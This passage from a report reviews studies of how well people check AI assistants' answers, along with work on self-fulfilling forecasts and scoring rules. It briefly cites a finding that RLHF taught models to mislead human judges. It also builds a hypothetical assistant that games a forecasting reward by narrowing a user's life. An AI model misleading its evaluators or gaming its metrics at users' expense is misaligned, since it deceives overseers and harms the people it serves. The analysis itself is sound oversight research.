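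The deference baseline is the score a person would get by accepting whatever the assistant says, which is 95 per cent here. If w is the share of solutions that are wrong, the baseline is 1 − w. A checker with catch rate c and false rejection rate f has a higher accuracy than this only if

w × c > (1 − w) × f

Suppose a person rejects 80 per cent of wrong solutions and 10 per cent of right ones. She beats the baseline of accepting every solution only if more than one solution in nine is wrong. If a better assistant is wrong 1 per cent of the time and she still catches 80 per cent of its errors, she must reject fewer than about 0.8 per cent of right solutions to beat the baseline. The baseline therefore gets harder to beat as assistants improve, even if people's ability to check solutions stays the same.

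Testers also have to choose what share of the solutions are wrong. If 5 per cent are, a person who judges 60 solutions will see about three wrong ones, far too few to estimate her catch rate. If half are, she sees 30, and the standard error of a catch rate of 80 per cent is about 7 percentage points. Testers can then use the two rates to calculate her accuracy for any other mix of right and wrong solutions. But people who find an error in every second solution may look harder than people who find one in twenty, so the test may overstate how many errors they would catch at work.

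### Early experiments

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people an AI assistant that had more relevant information than they did but often made mistakes. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. One group answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could question the assistant however they liked and had to decide what to believe.

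People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, so they beat the deference baseline, and up to 36 points higher than they did by themselves. But each of the two tasks had only five participants, and the results exclude one person from each task who had outscored the model without help. This exclusion suits a study of people who know less than their assistant, but it leaves four people in each average.

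OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) described an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries of short texts. Some also saw eight model-written critiques of each summary. People with critiques found 50 per cent more flaws in model-written summaries than people without them. When human writers had planted a subtle flaw in a summary, people with critiques spotted it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without them.

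A checking score should count both the flaws people find and the sound passages they wrongly object to, since critiques could increase both. OpenAI also acknowledges that the task was easy, because people need only about ten minutes to evaluate each summary.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on people's ratings (RLHF) made its wrong answers more convincing to the people who judged them. The share of errors a person catches therefore depends on the source of the errors. If testers collect their wrong solutions from an old model, they may overestimate how many of a newer model's errors that person would notice.

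### People who would have done better to copy

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could still beat their assistant on subjects they knew almost nothing about. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had picked questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would therefore score 75 per cent, the deference baseline. The researchers told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

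People working alone judged 55 per cent of the solutions correctly, hardly better than chance. After talking with the model, they judged 71 per cent correctly (confidence interval 68 to 74), though they would have scored higher still by copying the model's answers.

Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (about 38 per cent) answered it correctly. A rough calculation from the overall accuracy suggests that people also rejected the model's correct answers about 18 per cent of the time, so they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some degree. But because the right answers were three times as common, people lost about 103 correct answers while correcting 72 errors.

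Some of those 72 catches involved no checking. The model's replies vary, and in 20 of the conversations it had itself argued for the correct answer. Another 12 people had made a slip, looked the answer up, already known it or learned nothing useful from the model. The other 40 had got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies.

Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and found no clear difference in overall accuracy. The participants who hadn't read the arguments had better Brier scores, probably because they put more trust in a model that was right three times out of four. People can therefore also get good scores for their stated probabilities by deferring to the model.

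The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73 per cent, and those without it scored 74.

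Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and as a group they also scored 73 per cent. The best two, at 90 and 88 per cent, beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while the worst two scored 58 and 50. The group was small and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to it, so these scores are weak evidence that the AI's answers held back people who were good at research. But some people could find most of the answers by themselves.

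People who had seen GPT-4's answers were more confident in them after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even though later participants received a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Part of the increase could be reasonable, because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who looks up three and finds them correct has some reason to trust a fourth. A checker has to work out which statement the conclusion depends on and look that one up first.

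The model's list should have helped with this, but experts thought only about 40 per cent of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

### Another look at the early success

People could beat their assistant in 2022 but not in 2025. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues went back to the conversations that Bowman's team had recorded. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One would expect the opposite if long questioning had exposed the model's mistakes.

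They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose Nadia knows the answers to 30 per cent of a set of questions with four options each, and guesses the rest. Alone she will score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5 per cent

If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not she knows the answer, she can keep her own answers where she is sure and copy the model's elsewhere:

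0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79 per cent

She scores 9 points higher than the model and more than 30 points higher than she does unaided, which is roughly what Bowman and colleagues found. She does this without evaluating anything the model tells her. Her advantage over the model would shrink as models learned the facts she knows.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, because they may have talked longer about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong. On the questions about stories, conversations were equally long before right and wrong answers, so this strategy may explain only half of the original result.

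The later finding is more typical. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

If people change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, one remedy is to show them only the answers most likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's assistant had given to real users. Trained raters then established which sentences were accurate. An AI model that searched the web agreed with the raters on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for people recruited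 online, who could also search.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, the model was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences.

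They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows three of these ten groups. The figure of 45 is a rough estimate from the other results.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right (%) | Right when the AI was wrong (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
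| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Its search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Those plus its reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

People who saw everything accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts than people who saw nothing, but caught far fewer of its mistakes. A bonus for accuracy didn't fix this. People who saw only the evidence did better than those who saw nothing when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. The two forms of help are only 3.5 points apart in overall score, so that score alone would have hidden most of this difference.

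When another group of people judged the difficult sentences with the evidence, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1. By then the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. On the sentences where the model was unsure, seeing all of its output, including its confidence, lowered people's accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Jain and colleagues conclude that help has to change as people improve.

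This rise in unaided accuracy is the most hopeful sign in these studies that people can learn to check. But weaker participants may have left the pool, and some people had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, either of which could explain the rise. No separate group practised only without AI, so the study can't show whether the assistant contributed.

### Four weeks of judging the news

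Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested the same people repeatedly with and without an AI assistant. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They judged the items alone, discussed them with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without the AI. The analysis covers 67 of the 105 people who began. Most of the others dropped out, and the rest failed attention checks.

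With the AI, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points, but people were no better at judging new items without it at the start of later sessions. Before using the AI in week 4, they scored 6.8 points lower than in week 0 (confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). The drop could easily be chance, but the interval makes a large improvement unlikely.

Participants' accuracy on new items without the AI, tested straight after they had used it, fell more clearly. They scored 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may be the reason. Nobody did the same sessions without an AI, so we can't tell whether the assistant caused the fall. Boredom with the exercise could also explain it.

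The gain during the conversations doesn't show that people were checking the AI, either. Before the study began, the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that their AI misjudged. This left participants almost no AI mistakes to catch, so someone who always accepted its verdict could expect to score close to 100 per cent. People who started with a wrong judgment changed it in 81 per cent of conversations. Changing their minds was right here, but it would have been a bad habit with a less reliable assistant.

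Some participants nevertheless came to believe that they had learned. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical of the AI but more confident in it over time. One of the 18 complained in week 0 that the AI hadn't cited its sources, and said in week 4 that it had taught them to compare several sources.

### Knowing, deferring and learning to check

Someone who does well at judging solutions with an assistant may have known something it didn't, may have accepted its answers, or may have learned to check them. The same assisted score can come from any of these, but they lead to different results elsewhere:

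| Reason for the good score | When the assistant is wrong | Weeks later, on new solutions without help |
|---|---|---|
| She already knew some answers | Right mainly where her first answer was right | No better than a control group |
| She deferred | Usually wrong too | No better than a control group |
| She learned to check | Often right even where her first answer was wrong | Better than a control group |

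To tell them apart, testers could combine the best features of these experiments:

1. Choose problems that few participants can solve from memory, as Recchia and colleagues did, and record each person's answer and confidence before she sees the assistant's.
2. Include plenty of wrong solutions of the kind the assistant really produces, and report the catch rate and false rejection rate separately.
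3. Compare her assisted score with the deference baseline, and with the score she would have got by keeping her first answer whenever she was sure and copying the assistant otherwise.
4. A week or two later, have her judge new solutions without help, and compare her with an active-practice group and a no-practice group, as in Trattner's protocol.

The third step needs no extra participants, because testers can calculate both comparison scores from answers they already have. If Nadia beats both scores, she is probably evaluating what the assistant tells her. But she may have had that skill for years. Only the fourth step can show that she learned it, because prior knowledge is unlikely to explain a difference between randomly assigned groups. Accepting every solution can't help much, since a person who does so in an evenly mixed set will score 50 per cent.

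The difference between the groups in this last test is an Epistemic Transfer Effect (see "Comparing people with and without the assistant"). Testers should also include solutions from an unfamiliar subject. If Nadia improves only at checking solutions about pensions, she may have learned facts about pensions rather than a method, such as working backwards from the conclusion to the figure it depends on.

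### Errors that nobody looks for

People can do well on a checking test and still let errors through at work because they don't check for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 between early 2025 and April 2026.

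The number of people reviewing code grew by only half, and each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Suppose human reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faulty changes they look at, and faults are equally common in the changes they skip. If the share of changes they review falls from 89 to 68 per cent, the share of all faults they catch falls from 71 to 54 per cent, even though they are just as good at spotting them. Automated reviewers may catch some of the rest.

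The company saw no sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues say their measures would miss faults that are slow to appear or that make the code harder to maintain.

Public projects show a less clear pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without detectable AI use in open-source projects for AI research and development. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Over time, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code for both kinds of change, which suggests they were paying less attention to each change.

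A company could measure this directly by slipping harmless, known faults into a random sample of changes, then removing any uncaught ones before release. The catch rate would depend on both how often people check the changes and how well they do it.

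## How a prediction about oneself can make itself true

If Nadia predicts that she will be happy at the training company, the prediction may help to make her happy there. It can then come true even if she knew little about the job or about herself. By contrast, a pension comparison contains an error whether or not she says it does. Taking a checking test doesn't change its answers either, and most event forecasts don't affect the outcomes.

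### Prophecy, foresight and intention

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) includes his invented example of a bank run. Depositors believe the bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. Merton had already described the opposite case, a self-defeating prediction, in 1936. Here, a belief leads to behaviour that makes the belief untrue. For example, if Nadia is so sure of a pay rise that she doesn't prepare for her review, she may not get one.

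To tell whether a prediction was self-fulfilling, Biggs asks what would have happened if the person had believed something else. Suppose Nadia predicts that night shifts will exhaust her, and they do. Her prediction was partly self-fulfilling if dreading the next shift kept her awake during the day, but not if the shifts would have exhausted her just as much had she expected to cope.

Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief was true from the start. By that definition, someone who knows that hope will help her isn't making a self-fulfilling prophecy. Her score in a forecasting test will be the same whether or not she knows this, so a wider definition is more useful here. A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes more likely to come true because someone makes or hears it.

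"I will take the job" also tends to come true because of what the speaker has in mind, but it expresses an intention. The philosopher David Velleman argued that intentions are a kind of self-fulfilling belief. On his account, Nadia believes she will take the job partly because she knows that believing it will lead her to take it. While she is deciding, she is free to believe that she will take it or that she won't, since either belief would turn out correct. Velleman called this epistemic freedom.

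Other philosophers deny that people must believe they will do what they intend. In an example by Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen, intending to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that the tenth will be legible. Testers don't have to settle this dispute, but they need to consider how much of an outcome is up to the person. If they score Nadia's prediction about whether she will take the job, they mostly measure whether she sticks to decisions. Whether she will be happy in it also depends on her manager, the work and the commute, so she needs to know more to predict that.

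### Four routes to a happy year

Suppose Nadia says, "I will be happy in this job a year from now." Her prediction could help bring about a good rating in at least four ways.

Her prediction that she would be happy in the job could lead her to take it, and she can't be happy in a job she has turned down. The prediction doesn't make the job suit her any better, so "if I took it, I would be happy" is no more likely to be true than before. But it does affect which forecasts testers can score, since she can rate only a job she takes. *The Cost of Clairvoyance* describes a smaller choice of this kind. Three weeks before the release of a Star Wars film, people watched the trailer and predicted how happy and nostalgic the film would make them. Their forecasts of nostalgia predicted who went to see it, but their forecasts of happiness did not.

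The prediction could also affect her effort. Because she expects to stay, she learns her colleagues' names, finds a flat near the office and volunteers for a project she likes. All of this can make the job better.

Her expectations could change how she interprets what happens. If she expects to like her manager, she may read a curt email as a sign that he is busy, whereas a gloomier person would read it as hostile. In 1989 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues told students how funny a set of cartoons would be. Even when the cartoons didn't match what the students had been told to expect, their judgments sometimes moved towards it. But when they had to judge the cartoons more finely, they noticed the mismatch.

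People who notice that an experience differs from what they expected may react against the expectation, so high hopes can also lead to disappointment. In the Star Wars study, people who felt more happiness and nostalgia than they had forecast enjoyed the film more. This is weak evidence that modest expectations help, because people who feel happy during a film will usually say they enjoyed it, whatever they expected.

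Finally, Nadia may want to be consistent. She told her friends that she would love the job, and she doesn't like to admit mistakes, so she gives it 8 out of 10 when it feels like a 6.

Her choice and her effort change her life. Her interpretation doesn't change the job, but it can change how the job feels to her, which is a real change in her wellbeing. Her wish to be consistent with her prediction changes only the rating she gives. A tester with only that rating can't tell which of these happened.

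Even medical researchers find it hard to separate a change in what patients feel from a change in what they report. Biggs describes an operation for angina, a kind of chest pain, that at first seemed very effective. Surgeons then compared it with sham surgery and found that the operation itself had no physical benefit. The patients may have felt less pain because they expected to, or some may have reported less pain because they wanted to give an enthusiastic surgeon good news.

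### What happens when people are asked to predict

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman showed that simply asking people to predict their behaviour can change it. He asked some people whether they would agree to a certain request. Later, they received the real request, as did a control group who had made no prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, list the results of his three experiments:

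| Request | Agreed without having predicted (%) | Predicted they would agree (%) | Agreed after predicting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 67 | 29 | 33 |
| Sing the American national anthem over the telephone | 68 | 44 | 42 |
| Spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity | 4 | 48 | 31 |

As a group, these people's predictions were off by 38, 24 and 44 percentage points when compared with what others did without being asked for a prediction. Compared with what the predictors themselves went on to do, the predictions were off by only 4, 2 and 17 points, which makes the predictors seem to have known themselves fairly well. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". The experiments had only 36, 52 and 91 participants, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

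Early follow-up studies gave mixed results. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) telephoned students the evening before an American presidential election and asked some of them to predict whether they would vote. All of those asked said they would. Among 56 students whose voting the researchers could establish, 87 per cent of those who had made a prediction voted, compared with 62 per cent of the others. A later test with 1,139 people found almost no difference between the groups, with turnouts of 86 and 87 per cent, but turnout was already so high that a prediction had little room to raise it.

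Another experiment involved 95 members of a health club who hadn't been there for at least a month. Those who predicted whether they would use the club went about ten times in the next six months, twice as often as those who made no prediction. The difference was only just statistically significant.

Spangenberg and Greenwald noticed that the effect appeared mostly when people had too little experience to predict their own behaviour confidently. If that is right, Nadia's forecast about an unfamiliar job is more likely to influence the outcome than her forecast about the ward. But they based this on only 11 studies, some of which found no effect.

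*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. On average, asking people about their future behaviour changed it by 0.24 standard deviations. If 30 per cent of people would normally do something, this effect would raise the share to about 40 per cent. After a correction for studies that researchers probably left unpublished, the effect fell to 0.15, which would raise the share to about 36 per cent.

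Questions that asked for a prediction had an average effect of 0.29, while questions about intentions had an average effect of 0.12, which could be due to chance. Effects were larger in laboratories (0.38) than elsewhere (0.17), and they shrank as more time passed between the question and the behaviour. So a prediction about the coming year would probably influence behaviour less than one about this afternoon.

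These effects do not seem to come from people wanting their reports to match their predictions. If they did, they should be larger for self-reported behaviour than for behaviour that researchers observe or look up in records. Wood and colleagues found an effect of 0.19 for self-reported behaviour and 0.25 for objectively measured behaviour, and the difference was not statistically significant. So predictions can change what people do, at least sometimes, but the review found little support for any of the leading theories of why.

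More recent evidence suggests that the effect on health behaviour is much smaller. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06, which would raise the share of people who do something from 30 per cent to about 32. In six of the trials, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results later. The effect in those six was −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to +0.04).

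The six registered trials are a good reason to distrust the large early effects, but they don't show that predictions about oneself have no influence. In several of them, participants reported attitudes and intentions instead of making a prediction. In the largest, researchers posted questionnaires to people invited for cancer screening, some of whom probably never filled one in. Filling in a form about screening is also less likely to influence someone than spending an evening deciding that she will love her new job.

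### When an AI makes the prediction

People may also change their behaviour because they think an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy. Box A contains $1, and the participant may take both boxes or only Box B. The contents of Box B are fixed before she chooses, based on what an AI has supposedly predicted she will do. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

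Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. But someone who believes the AI can foresee her choice may give up the guaranteed $1 because she reasons that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it.

Naito and Shirado ran four experiments with 1,305 people. In the first two, which had 801 participants, the control groups learned that a random device had determined what was in Box B. Compared with these groups, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds that a person would give up the sure dollar by 3.39 (confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), raising the share who did so from about 18 to about 43 per cent. The researchers had chosen the "prediction" in advance without using an AI, and participants didn't see it before they chose.

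Participants may have taken only Box B because they thought the AI was accurate enough to make that worthwhile. If the AI is right with probability r, people who take only Box B will receive 3r dollars on average, and people who take both will receive r + 4(1 − r). Taking only Box B therefore yields more on average only if r is above two thirds. In the second experiment, participants in the AI groups expected it to be right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took two. So belief in the AI's accuracy can't fully explain the choice, even if people do reason this way.

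A third experiment used imaginary situations. In one, similar to Nadia's, a company has interviewed a job seeker and has already decided whether to make her an offer, based on a prediction of whether she will go to interviews elsewhere. Another company then invites her to an interview. Across this and two other stories, people gave up the extra opportunity more often when there was a prediction, whether an AI (27 per cent of cases) or a human expert (37 per cent) had made it, than when there was none (11 per cent).

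In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half, that they would take only Box B. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, which Naito and Shirado compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning can explain much of the rise, because when the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty, and people who kept choosing it alone earned nothing. Even so, the observed accuracy rose because people changed their choices, without any improvement in the AI.

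Telling people what an AI expects of them can have a different effect. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes*, gave 754 people 200 points each, worth £2, and asked how many they would give to a stranger. Some first saw a personal forecast, such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points," from a program trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions.

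People who saw a forecast that came directly from the AI gave 31.5 per cent of their points on average, compared with 35.8 per cent for people who saw none. Gorny and colleagues found no significant change in how far gifts fell outside the predicted range, although they had expected people to assert their freedom by moving away from the forecast, making it self-defeating. Many people gave less while staying within the range, so a test of whether the forecasts were correct could miss the change in behaviour.

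It isn't clear that the forecasts caused this change. Another group learned that a human expert had found the program unhelpful and that they would therefore get no forecast. They gave even less, about 29 per cent. Mentioning the expert's judgment, or making people think about being predicted, may have mattered as much as the forecasts themselves.

### Forecasts that stay correct

A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it in ways that change the outcome. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for forecasts of prices, to which buyers and sellers can react. Herbert Simon showed it the same year for elections, in which some voters respond to a forecast by backing the predicted winner and others by backing the underdog.

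The argument is simple for a probability. Let q be the forecast, and let p(q) be the chance of the event once someone has made that forecast. A fixed point is a forecast for which

p(q) = q

so it is still correct after its own effect. Imagine a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal line shows where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0, the chance can't be below the diagonal, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

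If there is a break in the curve relating a person's forecast to her actual chance of success, there may be no correct forecast for her to make. Suppose a contrary person has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a course if she forecasts less than 50 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance if she forecasts 50 or more, so that no forecast she makes can match her actual chance.

There can also be several fixed points. Suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of finishing if her forecast is below 40 per cent, an 80 per cent chance if it is above 60, and a steadily rising chance in between. She would be right whether she forecast 20, 50 or 80 per cent. She can't work out from her past which of these is correct, because that depends on which one she makes. This resembles Velleman's epistemic freedom, except that she is choosing between probabilities.

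An economist can avoid influencing a price by keeping her forecast private. If Nadia keeps a forecast about herself private, she still knows it, and that may be enough to affect her effort.

### When the honest forecast gets the worst score

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities when forecasts do not affect events. To see what can go wrong when they do, suppose Nadia starts a management course and forecasts that she will pass with probability q. If she is more confident, she studies harder, so her chance of passing is

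p = 0.2 + 0.6q

The only fixed point is the solution of q = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is 0.5. Her expected Brier score (lower is better) is still the sum of her error, (q − p)², and the uncertainty of the event, p(1 − p). Replacing p with 0.2 + 0.6q gives

0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q²

This expression is largest at q = 0.5 and smallest at the two ends. The table shows the two parts separately.

| Forecast | Chance of passing | Error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
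|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only correct forecast gets the worst score. The forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent get the best scores, though both are wrong by 20 points. Unlike in ordinary forecasting, Nadia can make the outcome less uncertain by making a more extreme forecast, and this improves her score more than the error worsens it.

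A weaker influence does less damage. If p = a + bq, her expected score is

a + (b − 2a)q + (1 − 2b)q²

When b is more than 0.5, as in the example, the best score always comes from saying 0 or 100 per cent. When b is smaller, the best-scoring forecast may lie in between, but it usually differs from the true chance. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the fixed point is 62.5 per cent, but Nadia would get a slightly better score by saying 66.7 per cent, which would make her true chance 63.3 per cent.

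A forecast can also be self-defeating. If confidence makes Nadia lazy, so that p = 0.8 − 0.6q, the fixed point is again 50 per cent. Forecasting 50 per cent now gets the best expected score, though that score is still only 0.25.

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and his colleagues showed that when forecasts influence events, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point, even under scoring rules that would otherwise reward honesty. Switching to another common rule doesn't necessarily help. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely, Nadia would do best by forecasting either about 84 per cent, which would make her actual chance about 70 per cent, or about 16 per cent, which would make it about 30 per cent.

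For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that special scoring rules can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. With more than two outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. A rule of the special kind, for which higher scores are better, is

score = e^(kq) × (o − q + 1/k)

where o is 1 if Nadia passes and 0 if she doesn't, and k is a number that the testers choose. In her case the best forecast under this rule is 0.5 + 1.5/k. If k is 30, she should say 55 per cent, and her true chance would be 53. But the rule would then multiply the result of a 90 per cent forecast by about 160,000 times as much as that of a 50 per cent forecast. A few confident people could decide the average of a whole group, so the rule would be of little use in a trial.

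### Forecasters who learn from their mistakes

Researchers in machine learning study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", which Juan Perdomo and his colleagues introduced in 2020. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the new data, its predictions change, and so does its customers' behaviour.

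Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one. A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own predictions produce, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model after accounting for each model's effect on the data. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that the data do not change too much in response to the predictions.

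In Nadia's example, the stable forecast is 50 per cent. Suppose successive groups of students like her take the course, and each group after the first uses the previous group's pass rate as its forecast. If the first group forecasts 90 per cent, 74 per cent of them will pass. The second group then forecasts 74 per cent, and about 64 per cent pass. The pass rate falls to 59 and 55 per cent in the next two groups and keeps approaching 50. Each group's forecast is closer to its actual pass rate than the last group's was, but its average Brier score is worse and fewer of its members pass. If students tried instead to get the best possible score, they would forecast either 0 or 100 per cent.

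The 0.6 in the example is invented, and influences this strong may be rare. The studies of self-prediction compare people who made a prediction with people who didn't, so they don't show how much predicting 80 per cent instead of 40 changes the outcome. If b were only 0.05, the distortion would usually be too small to notice. The distortion could be larger for outcomes that depend on months of effort, and for ratings the forecaster gives herself.

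### A useful forecast that shows little knowledge

Suppose a group of optimistic students all forecast a 90 per cent chance of passing and a group of discouraged students all forecast 10 per cent. By the formula above, 74 per cent of the optimistic students and 26 per cent of the discouraged students will pass. Both groups have an expected Brier score of 0.218, compared with 0.25 for students who correctly forecast 50 per cent.

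Going from 0.25 to 0.218 is an improvement of about 13 per cent, more than volunteers gained from the Good Judgment Project's training course. A tester who looked only at the scores might conclude that both extreme groups had learned something about themselves. Checking calibration would show that each group's predictions missed by 16 points, but not that the optimists were much better off, because calibration doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good.

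If passing the course is worth the work, Nadia has a good reason to prefer the optimists' forecast, which is too high but raises her chance of passing by 24 percentage points compared with the accurate one. In the earlier case with several fixed points, a forecast that helped her could also be accurate. She could say 80 per cent, study accordingly and have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Someone else could say 20 per cent and also be right. Both would have an expected Brier score of 0.16, so we couldn't tell from the score which of them had made better use of her freedom to choose.

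Optimism is less helpful when the goal is bad. If the course doesn't suit Nadia, a confident forecast may keep her enrolled and paying fees for another year. If she has moved to another city for the training company, expecting to be happy may help her through a difficult first month, but may also lead her to excuse a bullying manager. And if she says she is happy only to avoid admitting a mistake, she gains only a better forecasting score, and her friends may not realise that she needs help.

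People can also know how their own expectations affect them. Nadia would show self-knowledge if she could say that she has about a 74 per cent chance of passing when she is confident and a 26 per cent chance when she is discouraged. A test that asks her for a single probability doesn't let her express this. It also can't separate what she knew from what her forecast caused, unless testers take further precautions (see "Guarding the tests against influence on the user and the outcome").

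## Guarding the tests against influence on the user and the outcome

Suppose a company rewards its assistant whenever users correctly forecast their own lives, and Nadia uses it for a year. It advises her to stay on the ward, ask for the same shifts every week and eat lunch with the same colleague. When friends suggest a weekend away, it reminds her how badly she slept last time. By December she can predict her mood the next day almost perfectly, because her days are nearly identical.

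Suppose her mood at first averages 65 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15. If she predicts 65 every day, her average squared error is 15², or 225. By the end, her mood averages 50, with a standard deviation of 4, and predicting 50 every day gives an error of 16. Her error has fallen by 93 per cent, although she is still only predicting her average.

The Brier score has the same weakness, because it depends partly on how uncertain the event is. If Nadia has a 50 per cent chance of making a new friend this month, even a forecast that gives the correct probability has an expected score of 0.25. If the assistant's advice cuts that chance to 2 per cent, the expected score improves to about 0.02.

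Taking the assistant away wouldn't expose the problem. Two weeks later Nadia's life would still be narrow, so she would outperform a control group on questions about herself, and researchers would find a positive Epistemic Transfer Effect. The assistant would have caused the better scores, but the researchers would be wrong to conclude that it had taught her anything.

### Looking at a score and training on it

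Forecasting accuracy is more informative when researchers measure it in an assistant that wasn't designed to raise it. Once developers choose between assistants by their scores, they also favour any side effect that raises those scores.

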